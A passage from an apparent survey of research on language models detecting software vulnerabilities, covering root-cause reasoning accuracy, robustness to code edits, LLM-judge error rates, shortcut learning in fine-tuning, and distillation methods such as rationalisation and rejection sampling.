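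Naming the CWE helped most with NULL pointer dereferences, the category of the Intel driver flaw. The share of answers with wrong reasoning in this category, counting wrong verdicts too, fell from 72.5% to 52%. For integer overflows it stayed at 55.8%. This may be because a NULL pointer dereference is often caused by a missing check on some pointer, so naming the category nearly identifies the root cause, whereas a model told to look for an integer overflow must still work through the arithmetic.

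In the pairwise test, every model gave matching reasoning for both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs. These scores don't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that when a model identifies a flaw, it fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time, because the low scores could come mostly from failures on the vulnerable version. Suppose a model explains 40 of 100 flaws correctly and also explains the patch in 28 of those 40 cases. Its pairwise score is 28%, but it understands the patch in 70% of the cases where it understands the flaw.

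These results are for models from 2025 and earlier that saw the code once and couldn't look anything up. In an exploratory test in the same paper, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex fetched more code from the repository themselves and reached reasoning F1 scores of 78% and 81%, apparently on a different set of functions.

### Reasoning about edited programs

If a model finds the root cause by analysing the code, its explanation should still hold after an edit that doesn't change what the code does. Ullah and colleagues found that renaming functions or variables, or adding library functions, could cause wrong answers in up to 26% of cases for Google's PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4. Some of their edits were deliberately misleading, such as naming a safe function "vulnerable".

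Lu and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 programs from the Juliet suite, 20 from each of five CWEs. They removed the comments, names and printed messages that give away the label, then applied 26 kinds of edit, such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs. They did not change the lines containing the flaw. Every edited program had to compile, and two researchers checked that its meaning was the same. The table gives reasoning F1 before and after the edits for five of the ten models.

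| Model | Basic prompt | CWE given |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1% → 72.1% | 88.7% → 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% → 57.8% | 86.7% → 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% → 22.9% | 96.0% → 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5% → 11.9% | 67.3% → 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% → 24.1% | 51.5% → 57.8% |
| Average of all ten | 53.5% → 26.8% | 62.0% → 47.5% |

With the basic prompt, the average score halved. Lu and colleagues read this as direct evidence that the models rely on irrelevant features of the code, since the flaw hadn't changed. Such reliance probably explains part of the drop. But Juliet is a public test suite, so the models may have seen the original programs in training, and the edits would make those programs harder to recognize. Dead code also gives a model more to read and more places to suspect a flaw, which could slow a careful human reviewer too.

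On the edited programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 22.9% with the basic prompt and 80% when told which CWE to look for. It could evidently still follow the logic of most of these programs, so the edits seem to have hurt its ability to decide which problem to report. Only Claude Sonnet 4 avoided the general decline, and only when given the CWE. The researchers found that its answers explicitly identified the inserted edits.

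### Twelve ways for an analysis to fail

Two researchers read 400 of the answers, half labelled MATCH and half MISMATCH, and sorted the failures into 12 types in four groups.

| Group | Failure types |
|---|---|
| Focus | Analyses the wrong part of the code |
| Understanding the code | Loses track of data as it moves between variables and functions; misjudges which paths can run; misreads the logic inside one function; misreads what happens across function calls or in outside systems |
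| Logic | Ignores evidence against the conclusion, such as an existing check; treats a superficial feature as the cause; starts from a false assumption, for example about a library function; contradicts itself |
| Generation | Invents variables or calls; builds a far-fetched attack from weak clues; pads the answer with irrelevant boilerplate |

Of these types, treating a superficial feature as the cause is the most like a shortcut stated openly in the trace. The `strncpy` example probably combines two types, since the model focused on the wrong call and also wrongly assumed that `strncpy` made the code safer. Lu and colleagues often found such combinations. For instance, a model might misjudge which branch can run and then build the rest of its argument on that mistake.

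GPT-5 sorted all 2,846 answers with wrong reasoning into the same types. Failures of understanding and logic were the most common in every model. Ignoring contrary evidence was especially frequent, with 109 cases for DeepSeek-V3, while Grok-4 invented code in 21 cases. These counts are approximate. GPT-5's agreement with the researchers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

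Only 725 of the correct verdicts had wrong reasoning, so most of the 2,846 answers also had the wrong verdict. The counts therefore describe how these models failed in general. Correct verdicts with wrong reasoning might have a different mix of failures, perhaps with more superficial causes and fewer misread branches.

### The right category for the wrong reason

Comparing CWE numbers is easier than grading an explanation because it doesn't require a judge, but a model can name the right category and still explain the vulnerability incorrectly. In the codechat-bison example, the model correctly identified an out-of-bounds write but was wrong about how it happened.

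Li and colleagues measured how often this happens in 400 answers from Qwen3-4B, the small model they later trained. They accepted either the exact CWE or its direct parent in the official hierarchy. For example, for a use-after-free (CWE-416, using memory the program has already released), they also accepted CWE-825, the broader category of expired pointers, but not CWE-119, which covers many kinds of memory errors.

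Qwen3-4B correctly classified code as vulnerable 138 times. In 16 of those cases, its output also included the right CWE. In 9 of the 16, the stated root cause was unrelated to the documented flaw, which leaves 7 outputs with the right verdict, category and cause.

Scoring by CWE match also marked correct reasoning as wrong often enough to matter. Of the 122 answers with a mismatched CWE, 6.6%, or about 8, described the right root cause. One flaw can reasonably belong to several CWE categories. For instance, an unchecked length could be an input validation error or a buffer overflow.

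Sixteen answers is a tiny sample. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison in *VULPO* on 6,560 answers from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528. The table shows both results, and some of its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "vulnerable" verdicts | 138 | 5,527 |
| Right CWE | 16 | 1,907 |
| Right CWE and right cause | 7 | about 1,634 |
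| Wrong CWE but right cause | about 8 | about 272 |
| Right cause in total | about 15 | about 1,906 |

The right CWE is a much better sign of a correct analysis for DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model, than for Qwen3-4B. Among answers with the right CWE, 86% of DeepSeek-R1's also gave the right cause, compared with 44% of Qwen3-4B's. The verdict alone is a poor sign for both models. Only about a third of DeepSeek-R1's correct "vulnerable" verdicts came with the right cause, and about a ninth of Qwen3-4B's did.

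CWE scoring and root-cause scoring also give almost identical totals, 16 and 15 for one model and 1,907 and 1,906 for the other, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. CWE matching therefore barely changes the average on these numbers, although Li and colleagues say that it overestimates performance. But more than half of the Qwen3-4B answers that it accepts have the wrong cause, which would do harm if the score were used to choose training examples.

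### How often the judges are wrong

A judge model can make mistakes too, so Li and colleagues had three candidates judge 400 of Qwen3-4B's answers about vulnerable code and checked the results by hand. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong 59 times, GPT-OSS-20B 5 times and GPT-OSS-120B once. In all 59 of its errors, GPT-4.1 mini accepted a wrong analysis, mostly because the analysis named a similar type of vulnerability. Like CWE matching, it tended to check the type of vulnerability and neglect the cause.

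GPT-4.1 mini is a worse judge than its error rate of 59 in 400, about 15%, suggests. Qwen3-4B finds the target flaw in only about 9% of the vulnerable functions in this test set, so probably around 35 of its 400 analyses were right. A judge that rejected every analysis would have been correct about 365 times, more often than GPT-4.1 mini. If GPT-4.1 mini accepted 59 wrong analyses and the 35 or so right ones, most of the analyses it accepted were wrong.

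GPT-OSS-120B did far better, even though its Pairwise Pass@1 was only 22% when Li and colleagues tested it as a vulnerability detector in *VULPO*. Comparing an analysis with a known answer is evidently much easier than producing the analysis.

The judge's single error in 400 probably still overstates its accuracy on other models' answers. Li and colleagues also trained a detector using GPT-OSS-120B's judgments as the reward, and worried that it might have learned to produce answers that suited that particular judge. So they had Qwen3.5-122B, a model of similar size, rescore the trained detector's answers. Pairwise Pass@1 hardly changed, from 21.1% to 20.9%, which is good evidence that the overall score doesn't depend on one judge's quirks. But Cohen's kappa between the two judges was 0.85, which, given the detector's scores, means they disagreed on roughly 4% to 7% of answers. At least one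 judge is wrong in each disagreement, so one or both must have made mistakes much more often than once in 400.

GPT-5, the judge in the study by Lu and colleagues, was slightly too strict, the opposite of GPT-4.1 mini's error. When the researchers compared its labels with their own reading of the answers, 9% of its MISMATCH labels and 1.5% of its MATCH labels were wrong. If the same error rates apply to the 2,394 correct verdicts, about 65 of the 725 mismatches had sound reasoning and about 25 of the 1,669 matches did not. The share with wrong reasoning would then be 28.6% instead of 30.3%, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

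GPT-5 also wrote the references it judged against, so a mistake in a reference could go unnoticed if GPT-5 repeated it when judging. This is unlikely for the 114 CVEs in the test because the researchers independently checked 100 root causes, but most of the other references had no such check.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports similar results for its judge. Two security researchers labelled 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other every time and with the judge on 48. In the other two cases, the judge had rejected correct findings. The team then checked every finding the judge had accepted in the whole evaluation and found one mistake. Checking all the acceptances is good practice because wrong acceptances inflate a detector's score and a small random sample can easily miss them.

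### Flaws outside the reference

Even a perfect judge can only compare an analysis with the reference, which describes one flaw, and real code may contain others. If a model overlooks the documented flaw but reports a genuine one that nobody has recorded, the judge will mark its root cause wrong. *DREA* (2026) deliberately counts a plausible but different vulnerability as inaccurate reasoning. Accepting anything plausible would reward a model for inventing flaws. *DREA* also reports a "Lucky Hit Rate" for correct verdicts with incorrect reasoning.

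Li and colleagues score analyses of patched code leniently. They know only that the target flaw is gone, so their judge marks an analysis as incorrect only if it reports a flaw with exactly the same root cause. An alarm about anything else is labeled "unknown" and counts as a true negative. They acknowledge that the resulting precision is an upper bound.

The bound may be very loose. A detector could report the missing NULL check and five imaginary flaws in the old Intel driver, then report the same five in the patched one. It would earn full credit for the pair, although ten of its eleven reports would waste a developer's time.

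In the tests Li and colleagues report in *VULPO*, DeepSeek-R1-0528 did not report the target flaw in either the vulnerable or the patched version in 69% of its answer pairs. Yet it called the code vulnerable in 84% of its answers about vulnerable functions, so in at least half of all pairs it must have reported some other flaw in the vulnerable version. If it did the same for patched code, many of its "true negatives" were alarms about other flaws, real or imaginary. A low false positive rate under this scoring means only that a model seldom reports the old flaw after the fix. Finding out how many of its other alarms are real would take an expert, or a working exploit for each one.

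## What fine-tuning teaches with and without written reasoning

Most of the models in the previous section were not trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning them on vulnerability data might improve their analysis, or it might just teach them the shortcuts in the data more thoroughly. TrapEval, a 2026 evaluation framework, examines both possibilities and tests whether including written reasoning in the training examples helps.

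### Two datasets and three symptoms

TrapEval has two datasets. V2P pairs vulnerable functions with their patched versions, while V2N combines vulnerable functions with an equal number of unrelated normal ones. A model can score well on V2N just by learning which tasks tend to involve vulnerable code (managing memory more than processing text, say). This doesn't help on V2P, where both versions of a function do the same task.

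The TrapEval researchers fine-tuned five open models with about seven or eight billion parameters each. In one condition the training answer was a single sentence, "The code is vulnerable" or "The code is safe". In the other it also included a reasoning trace. They used a cheap form of SFT called LoRA, which leaves each of the model's weight matrices $W_0$ unchanged and trains a small correction to it:

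$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, the correction has about 65,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$.

The researchers suspected that models fine-tuned on verdicts learn what vulnerable code is usually for rather than what is wrong with it. They call this the "Semantic Trap" and looked for three symptoms. A trapped model's score should depend heavily on whether the safe examples are patched versions of the vulnerable code or unrelated code. The model should do better on vulnerable–patched pairs when the patch changed more of the text. Its verdicts should also change after edits that don't affect what the program does.

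### A good score that disappears on patched code

Qwen3-8B, trained on V2N without reasoning, reached an F1 of 83.65% on V2N's test set. On V2P, the same model flagged nearly all of the code, both vulnerable (97.46% recall) and repaired (94.38% false positive rate).

Its F1 on V2P was still 72.69%, which looks like a partial success. To see what it's worth, let $v$ be the share of test samples that are vulnerable, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate. The F1 formula from the first section then becomes

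$$F1 = \frac{2vr}{vr + v + (1-v)f}$$

Putting in the model's three reported rates and solving for $v$ gives about 0.572, so some 57% of the test samples must be vulnerable. A program that answers "vulnerable" every time has $r = f = 1$, and its score would be

$$F1 = \frac{2v}{1+v} = \frac{2 \times 0.572}{1.572} \approx 72.8\%$$

So the fine-tuned model did no better on V2P than a program that never reads the code. The other four models did no better either, with F1 scores between 72.4% and 72.9% and false positive rates of 94% or 95%.

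This is good evidence that the V2N score came mostly from something other than the flaws. V2N contains no patched functions as safe examples, so nothing in the models' training showed them that a function of a risky type can be safe once fixed. A developer who runs such a detector before and after a fix would almost always get the same answer both times.

### Training on pairs

F1 hides this problem, so this section uses a measure that doesn't rise when a model simply flags more code: recall minus the false positive rate (Youden's index), called "the gap" here. A model that flags functions without regard to the flaw has the same recall and false positive rate, so its gap is zero however often it flags. Qwen3-8B's gap on V2P was 3.1 points, compared with 100 for a perfect detector.

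Training on V2P instead of V2N does better on this measure. In an earlier version of the study, which trained only on verdicts, training and testing on V2P raised the five models' gaps from between 0.6 and 3.1 points to between 6 and 13. The F1 scores greatly exaggerate the improvement. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's F1 rose from 2.7% to 67.6%, mainly because the model had flagged hardly any code before training. Afterward it flagged 77% of the vulnerable functions and 64% of the patched ones.

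TrapEval argues that V2P scores are low because the pairs remove the functional shortcut, and that the scores therefore realistically measure how well the models understand security. But the models trained on V2P did even worse on V2N, where the gaps ranged from −3.9 to 1.0. If they had learned to recognise flaws, even unreliably, they should have told flawed functions from ordinary ones at least slightly better than chance.

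More likely, the models learned to recognise patches, the shortcut that Nie and colleagues suspected when their own training on patched functions failed. The false positive rates of 69% to 80% on V2N's normal code make that suspicion considerably more credible.

### The same ability with a different threshold

*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) provides independent evidence. They collected vulnerable and patched code for 417 Linux kernel CVEs, removed changes unrelated to security, and kept related functions and type definitions together. They used LoRA to fine-tune three models separately on each of five public datasets, producing 15 versions, and asked for verdicts without step-by-step reasoning. The models could abstain.

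The results for Llama 3.1 8B on CVEs from before 2025 are striking:

| Training | Vulnerable code it flagged | Patched code it called safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 68.2% |
| PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% |
| VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% |

One dataset produced a model that almost never flags code as vulnerable, and the other produced one that nearly always does. Yet the two columns average 49% to 50% in every row, no better than guessing. Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that fine-tuning changes the threshold at which a model labels code vulnerable but teaches it nothing about security.

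Another of their models, Qwen3-4B, improved because fine-tuning taught it to answer, so its gains don't contradict this finding. The untrained model had abstained on most of the samples, and abstentions counted as errors. Fine-tuning raised its overall accuracy from 11.9% to about 40–50%, depending on the dataset. Its best version got 50.4%, the highest score of all 15.

Training improved Qwen3-4B's results on CVEs from 2025 by nearly the same amount whether or not the training dataset covered the kind of weakness (CWE) involved, which again suggests a general change in how the model answers.

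Training on verdicts alone may even make a model worse. After training on Devign, which has no CWE labels, Llama's accuracy at naming the broad family of a weakness fell by 49 points. Zibaeirad and Vieira call this catastrophic forgetting. Another possible explanation is that the training broke the model's ability to give usable answers, since it also abstained on about 96% of the older samples when asked for a verdict.

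### What changes when the examples include reasoning

In TrapEval, adding reasoning traces to the training examples seemed to reduce false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on V2N and tested on V2P, had a false positive rate of 94.4% without the traces and 64.6% with them. TrapEval takes this as evidence that reasoning reduces the model's dependence on surface patterns.

But its recall also fell, from 97.0% to 69.4%. The table shows the gap between recall and false positive rate, in percentage points, first without reasoning and then with it. The first two columns of results come from models trained on V2N. The last comes from a separate experiment that used V2P for both training and testing and kept both halves of every pair together. That column averages the three groups with the smallest patches, which contain about four-fifths of the samples.

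| Model | V2N → V2N | V2N → V2P | V2P → V2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.5 → 36.1 | 3.4 → 3.3 | 13.7 → 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.3 → 37.1 | 2.6 → 4.8 | 9.9 → 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 49.7 → 24.4 | 1.7 → 5.9 | 3.9 → 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 58.5 → 31.0 | 2.6 → 5.0 | 8.8 → 1.8 |

The middle results favour reasoning most, because the gap grew for three of the four models. But it grew by only two to four points, while the false positive rates fell by 30 to 55 points. Most of the drop in false alarms came from the models flagging less code, both vulnerable and safe.

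Even the small growth in the gap may not be a real improvement. When a model flags nearly everything, its recall and false positive rate are both close to 100%, so the gap between them must be small. Suppose that Llama gives each function a suspicion score and flags it above some threshold, and that the scores of vulnerable and patched functions follow two bell curves of equal width. Llama's rates without reasoning would then put the centres of the curves 0.29 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold alone until the false positive rate fell to 64.6% would leave recall at about 75%, compared with 69% for the model trained with reasoning. The same calculation also favours training without reasoning for the other three models. The result depends on the assumed shape of the curves, especially at rates this extreme, but it shows that wider gaps don't prove better analysis.

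The gap shrank for every model trained on V2P, including Qwen3-8B, where it fell from 11.1 to 6.0. Reasoning didn't reliably reduce false alarms here either. Llama's false positive rate rose from 32% to 44%, and DeepSeek-Coder's from 26% to 45%. These increases count against the researchers' explanation that a model which has to write out its reasoning becomes more conservative and answers "safe" whenever it can't complete an argument for a flaw. The explanation may hold for the models trained on V2N, but it can't be a general rule.

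The V2N → V2N results are harder to interpret. The gap fell by 24 to 28 points. Much of the original gap came from recognising the type of code, so the fall may mean that the models trained with reasoning use that shortcut less, which would be an improvement. But they did not become clearly better on V2P, as they should have if they had replaced the shortcut with an ability to find flaws.

Another possible explanation for the weaker shortcut is that models trained on traces get less practice at predicting labels. When the example answer is one short sentence, the model has little to learn except whether to write "vulnerable" or "safe", so training concentrates on whatever predicts that word. In a trace of several hundred tokens, the verdict is a tiny part of what the model has to imitate. Training on traces of the same length that had nothing to do with the flaw would help to separate these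 explanations.

F1 was also lower with reasoning in almost every TrapEval comparison. On V2P, for example, the F1 of the Llama model trained on V2N fell from 72.5% to 63.7%. However, a program that always answers "vulnerable" scores about 72.5% on V2P, so this drop is hardly a loss of ability. The apparent benefit of reasoning (fewer false alarms) and its apparent drawback (lower F1) both come mostly from the model flagging code less often.

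### Larger patches and smaller ones

The V2P → V2P experiment tested the second symptom. The researchers measured the similarity between the two versions of each function with CodeBLEU, a score that combines matches in token sequences, syntax and data flow (how values pass between variables). A score of 1 means the versions are the same by these measures. They sorted the pairs into five groups, from above 0.95 down to 0.75–0.80, and left out the few pairs below 0.75.

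Without reasoning, all five models did better when the patch was larger. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 53.8% on the most similar pairs to 64.1% on the least similar, and its F1 from 50.4% to 63.1%. The correlations between similarity and performance were negative and statistically significant for every model, but small, from −0.03 to −0.07. With reasoning, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to almost zero, and none was significant.

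The researchers call the effect without reasoning "a weak but systematic bias". The correlations make it look weaker than it is. Each verdict is either right or wrong, so a feature that raises accuracy by ten points still correlates only weakly with whether a given verdict is right. A rise in accuracy from 54% to 64% is large for models that start so close to chance.

It is much less clear whether this is a sign of a shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that a one-line patch is harder for anybody to notice, including human experts. A detector that really analysed the code but sometimes overlooked things would also do better on larger patches, so the result fits such a detector as well as it fits one that responds to the amount of changed text.

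The researchers are just as careful about the missing correlation in the models trained with reasoning. For some of the five models, the difference between the two correlations was small enough that it could be due to chance. They also suspect a floor effect, in which scores were already so low that patch size could barely affect them. They attribute this to low recall, but that doesn't quite fit this experiment, because three of the models had higher recall with reasoning on the pairs with the smallest patches. Accuracy does support a floor effect. For four of the models, it stayed between 51% and 56% in every group, which is close to guessing and leaves little room for a trend.

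### Edits that leave the flaw alone

For the third symptom, the researchers made seven edited copies of each test function:

- a parameter with a random new name
- a random new name for the function itself
- a block of code that can never run
- random text or code inside comments
- extra spaces and tabs
- extra line breaks
- an additional function that nothing uses

The study's best evidence for reasoning comes from the edited code. Without reasoning, the models' F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points on that code. With reasoning, most of the declines were about 1.1 points or less, and a few scores improved slightly.

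The earlier version of the study shows that F1 scores can fall because a model flags fewer functions, both vulnerable and patched. It took models trained on V2N without reasoning and tested them on V2P functions from particular CWEs. For out-of-bounds writes, the edits lowered recall by 12 to 22 points and the false positive rate by 12 to 24. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, went from flagging 98% of the vulnerable functions and 96% of the patched ones to flagging 76% and 73%. Accuracy was close to 50% before the edits and hardly changed.

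Adding spaces, comments or dead code changed many "vulnerable" verdicts to "safe", whether or not the flaw was there. This is clear evidence that the verdicts depended on irrelevant features. It doesn't show that the edits made the models worse at finding flaws, because the models had almost no ability to find them in these pairs before the edits.

Stable scores are weaker evidence in the other direction. A detector that guessed at random would have nearly the same F1 before and after any edit, although about half of its verdicts would change. The models trained with reasoning performed close to chance on V2P. Their stability would be stronger evidence on V2N, where they did distinguish the two classes, and stronger still with a count of the individual verdicts that changed. F1 also doesn't measure the reasoning traces, so it would stay the same if a model kept its verdicts but attributed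 a vulnerability to a different line.

### Where the written analyses go wrong

The researchers then examined the traces behind wrong verdicts. A language model acting as evaluator read the code, a reference explanation and the fine-tuned model's trace, and described what had gone wrong. From 3,000 of these descriptions it drew up eight categories, and then it assigned every failure to one of them:

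| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Control flow | Misjudges which lines can run, or in what order |
| Library behaviour | Assumes that a known function is unsafe or works differently than it does |
| Missing context | Ignores what callers guarantee or where the code runs |
| Types and arithmetic | Misunderstands signed numbers, overflow or memory layout |
| Vulnerability definitions | Notices an issue but puts it in the wrong category, or reports a risk that doesn't meet the definition |
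| Concurrency and lifetimes | Misjudges locks, reference counts or when memory is released |
| Trust in inputs | Treats safe data as hostile, or hostile data as safe |
| Invented code | Describes variables, calls or behaviour that aren't there |

The invented trace about the Intel driver, which claimed that `devm_kasprintf` could overflow its buffer, would fall under library behaviour.

False alarms and missed flaws had different causes. When Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on V2N and tested on V2P, control-flow errors made up 32.0% of its false alarms but only 6.1% of its missed flaws, and errors about library behaviour made up 17.7% and 5.2%. When DeepSeek-Coder was trained and tested on V2N, errors about vulnerability definitions made up 21.7% of its false alarms and 37.0% of its missed flaws, and errors about concurrency and lifetimes made up 10.0% and 24.6%. Errors about vulnerability definitions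 were the most common category overall.

The failures described often look like pattern matching written out as prose. For example, a model's trace might flag a missing check without considering that the caller does the checking or that the value can't be wrong at that point. But some of these failures may come from the dataset, since a function shown alone comes without its callers, so "missing context" isn't entirely a reasoning error.

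The distribution of errors was similar whichever dataset the models were trained on. The researchers conclude that the errors come from general limits of these models. That is plausible, but the distributions could also look alike because one evaluator sorted all the errors into its own categories. The researchers warn that the proportions describe that evaluator's output, not what happens inside the models.

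Lu and colleagues identified failure types that overlap with these, but they also applied theirs to correct verdicts with wrong explanations. TrapEval analyzes only wrong verdicts, so it can't show how often a model trained on traces reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, the failure that written reasoning is most likely to hide.

### Traces written with the answer in view

TrapEval argues that larger models would probably fall into the same trap, because the problem lies in how the models learn. This is still a prediction, because the paper tested no model above eight billion parameters and both studies used only LoRA.

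The source of the reasoning traces limits the results more seriously. The teacher model received the dataset's label for each function and wrote an explanation that led to it, a method called rationalisation. This may work well when the label is right and the flaw is obvious. But if the teacher can't find the flaw, or the function is a harmless caller that the dataset wrongly labels vulnerable, it still has to argue for "vulnerable". Training on explanations written to fit a label could teach the student to make the same kinds of false claims about control flow and library functions that the evaluator found.

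Other ways of collecting traces don't give the teacher the answer. Nie and colleagues, for example, discarded traces that ended in the wrong verdict. TrapEval tested training on rationalised traces in fairly small models, so its weak results for reasoning may not apply to traces from a teacher that had to find the flaw itself.

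## Training on selected explanations and on pairs of good and bad ones

TrapEval's teacher model could see the label when it wrote its explanations, and the students trained on them still performed close to chance on patched code. Two possible remedies are to select the explanations more carefully before training and to show the student bad analyses alongside good ones. Both have produced detectors with good published scores, but some of these detectors score much lower when a judge checks whether they identified the correct root cause.

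### From teacher to student

Distillation means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. For a vulnerability detector, it usually goes like this:

1. The developers collect functions whose labels they know.
2. They send each function to the teacher, with or without extra information about the flaw, and ask for an analysis and a verdict.
3. They discard the analyses that fail some check.
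4. They remove any extra information from the prompts, because the student won't have it when it analyses new code.
5. They fine-tune the student to reproduce the remaining analyses.

For example, in *CodeVulReason*, Li and Zhu used frontier reasoning models to generate traces for functions from DiverseVul and another dataset, then curated the results. Many of DiverseVul's labels are wrong, so if developers keep only the traces that agree with them, they will sometimes keep a teacher model's false alarm about a harmless caller and discard its correct "not vulnerable" verdict.

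The two main ways to collect traces differ in steps 2 and 3. In rejection sampling, the teacher sees only what the student will see, and the developers sample several traces and keep those that pass the check. In rationalisation, TrapEval's method, the teacher is given the answer, so almost every trace reaches the correct conclusion. Rejection sampling loses the flaws that the teacher can't find, so the student trains mostly on easier examples. Rationalisation keeps the harder flaws, but its traces are more likely to justify the answer superficially.

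### A teacher that knows the answer

Li and colleagues compared the two methods using the same student, Qwen3-4B, and the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528. For rejection sampling, the teacher wrote eight analyses of each function. GPT-OSS-120B, their judge model, compared the root cause stated in each analysis with the real one, and the researchers kept a function in the training data only if at least one analysis was right.

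For rationalisation, the teacher received the CWE, the CVE description, the developer's commit message and the diff. The prompt labelled this information the "Answer Key" and instructed the teacher to simulate a "Blind Audit" and never to mention a CVE, a patch or a fix.

The student trained by rejection sampling had a Pairwise Pass@1 about three times that of the student trained by rationalisation (201.7% higher). In the paper's main comparison, a model trained by rejection sampling scored 14.95%. If that is the same model, the rationalised one scored about 5%, below the 7.45% that Qwen3-4B scored without further training.

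The rationalised student learned to hallucinate, citing CVE numbers and reporting types of vulnerability that had no basis in the code it was given. Li and colleagues attribute this to the teacher having information that was missing from the student's input.

A little probability shows why this difference matters. Call the code $C$, the reasoning trace $R$ and the answer key $K$. The teacher writes its trace from both $C$ and $K$, but the student has only $C$. Fine-tuning rewards the student for giving the teacher's traces a high probability, and the best it can do is to average over all the answer keys that might go with such code:

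$$P_{\text{student}}(R \mid C) = \sum_K P(K \mid C)\; P_{\text{teacher}}(R \mid C, K)$$

A student model that learned this perfectly would in effect pick an answer at random, weighted by how likely each one is given the code, and write an explanation as confident as the teacher's. This does little harm when the flaw is obvious, because one answer is far more likely than the rest. When the flaw is subtle, the student will often pick and defend the wrong answer. The problem is worst for CVE numbers, because nothing in a function determines its number.

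Rationalised traces may also leave out the search for the flaw. A teacher model that has been told about the missing check in the Intel driver can go straight to `devm_kasprintf`. A student model analysing new code has to consider every call and decide which ones are safe, and it won't learn to do this from a trace that starts at the right line.

The student learned to cite CVEs even though the prompt had banned any mention of them. It probably picked this up from the long reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before its final answer, where DeepSeek-R1 could consult the key openly. Li and colleagues deleted this reasoning, kept only answers that revealed nothing from the key, and trained another student on those. Its Pairwise Pass@1 was 37% higher than the first rationalised student's, but still less than half that of the student trained by rejection sampling.

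This second student also lost the benefit of extended reasoning, so its low score doesn't prove that clean rationalised traces would fail. Li and colleagues suggest having another model remove the leaked information from the reasoning and leave the rest intact, which would be a fairer test of rationalisation. For now, the experiment is strong evidence against training on the teacher's unedited rationalised traces.

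### The VulnLLM-R recipe

Nie and colleagues built their detector, VulnLLM-R, by rejection sampling. The student model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training set had about 13,000 samples of Python, C and C++ code, some of them spanning several functions.

Nie and colleagues used two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, because the two reason differently and tend to make different errors (one may raise more false alarms and the other miss more flaws). Each teacher analysed each sample eight times. The researchers kept the shortest trace that ended in the correct answer, and dropped samples whose code and trace together exceeded 32,000 tokens.

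Most samples had no correct trace at this point. Nie and colleagues studied typical failures and wrote 73 guidelines, which they call constitutions, for 19 CWEs. The one for NULL pointer dereferences is to check that the code validates pointers before using them. The teachers then retried the failed samples with these guidelines in the prompt, which recovered about 30% more training data.

Nie and colleagues then removed the guidelines from the prompts, so here too the student learns from a teacher that had information the student lacks. But a guideline is the same for every sample in its category, so a student can learn the rule from repeated examples, which it can't do with a CVE number.

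Some guidelines nearly reveal the answer. CWE-367 covers race conditions in which something changes between a check and the action that relies on it, and its guideline begins, "Identify that the benign code does not perform a separate check". A teacher given this guideline with a safe function can infer almost directly that the function is safe.

The student was trained first on the full traces, then on summaries in which DeepSeek-R1 had kept only the important steps. Simpler ways to shorten the reasoning had failed. The teachers did not follow instructions to think briefly, and cutting their traces off at a fixed length broke the logic and made the student worse.

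When it analyses new code, VulnLLM-R answers four times to produce a shortlist of two to five CWEs, then makes a final decision among them. Nie and colleagues measured its F1 score for naming the correct CWE. It scored higher than both of its teachers and two commercial models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while writing only 362 tokens on average.

VulnLLM-R outperformed its teachers, which is unusual for a student model. Nie and colleagues credit the filtering, the guidelines and the use of two teachers. VulnLLM-R also had an advantage because most of its test samples came from the same datasets as its training samples. It could learn how those datasets use their labels, while the other models had only a prompt.

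### Familiar and unfamiliar weaknesses

Nie and colleagues also trained versions of the model without parts of the recipe. One was trained only on the final answers, and another on both teachers' raw traces, without the filtering, guidelines or summaries. The table gives F1 for each language, on all test samples and on those from CWEs absent from training. The training data contained no Java.

| Training | Python, all | Python, unseen CWEs | C, all | C, unseen CWEs | Java |
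|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 72.3% | 71.9% | 73.7% | 77.6% | 87.0% |
| Answers only | 79.7% | 49.7% | 78.4% | 68.3% | 72.7% |
| Raw traces | 67.5% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 35.9% | 69.0% |

The answers-only model did best on the full Python and C tests. Those tests include the unseen CWEs, on which it did worse, so its lead on familiar CWEs must be larger than the table shows. Nie and colleagues instead emphasise that the reasoning model holds up on unseen CWEs and on Java.

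Both results fit the idea that training on answers alone teaches shortcuts. A feature that correlates with the label in one category of weakness will raise the score there but be useless in another. These results are better evidence for training on written reasoning than anything in TrapEval, where models trained on reasoning traces showed no clear gain in telling vulnerable code from patched code.

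But the Python test has 142 functions, and only some of them cover the six unseen CWEs, so the 30-point drop may be based on a few dozen cases. The Java test is much larger, but all 5,809 samples come from the Juliet suite, which also supplied C and C++ programs for training. Some of the 87% may therefore come from training on programs written in a similar style. The answers-only model had the same advantage but scored 14 points lower.

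Training on the raw traces gave the worst results in four of the five columns, which suggests that distilling from raw traces can be worse than training on labels alone. In a separate comparison, filtering and guidelines together improved the model over raw traces, and adding the summaries improved it further. Nie and colleagues did not test filtering and guidelines separately, so either might account for most of the first gain.

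### What a correct answer can hide

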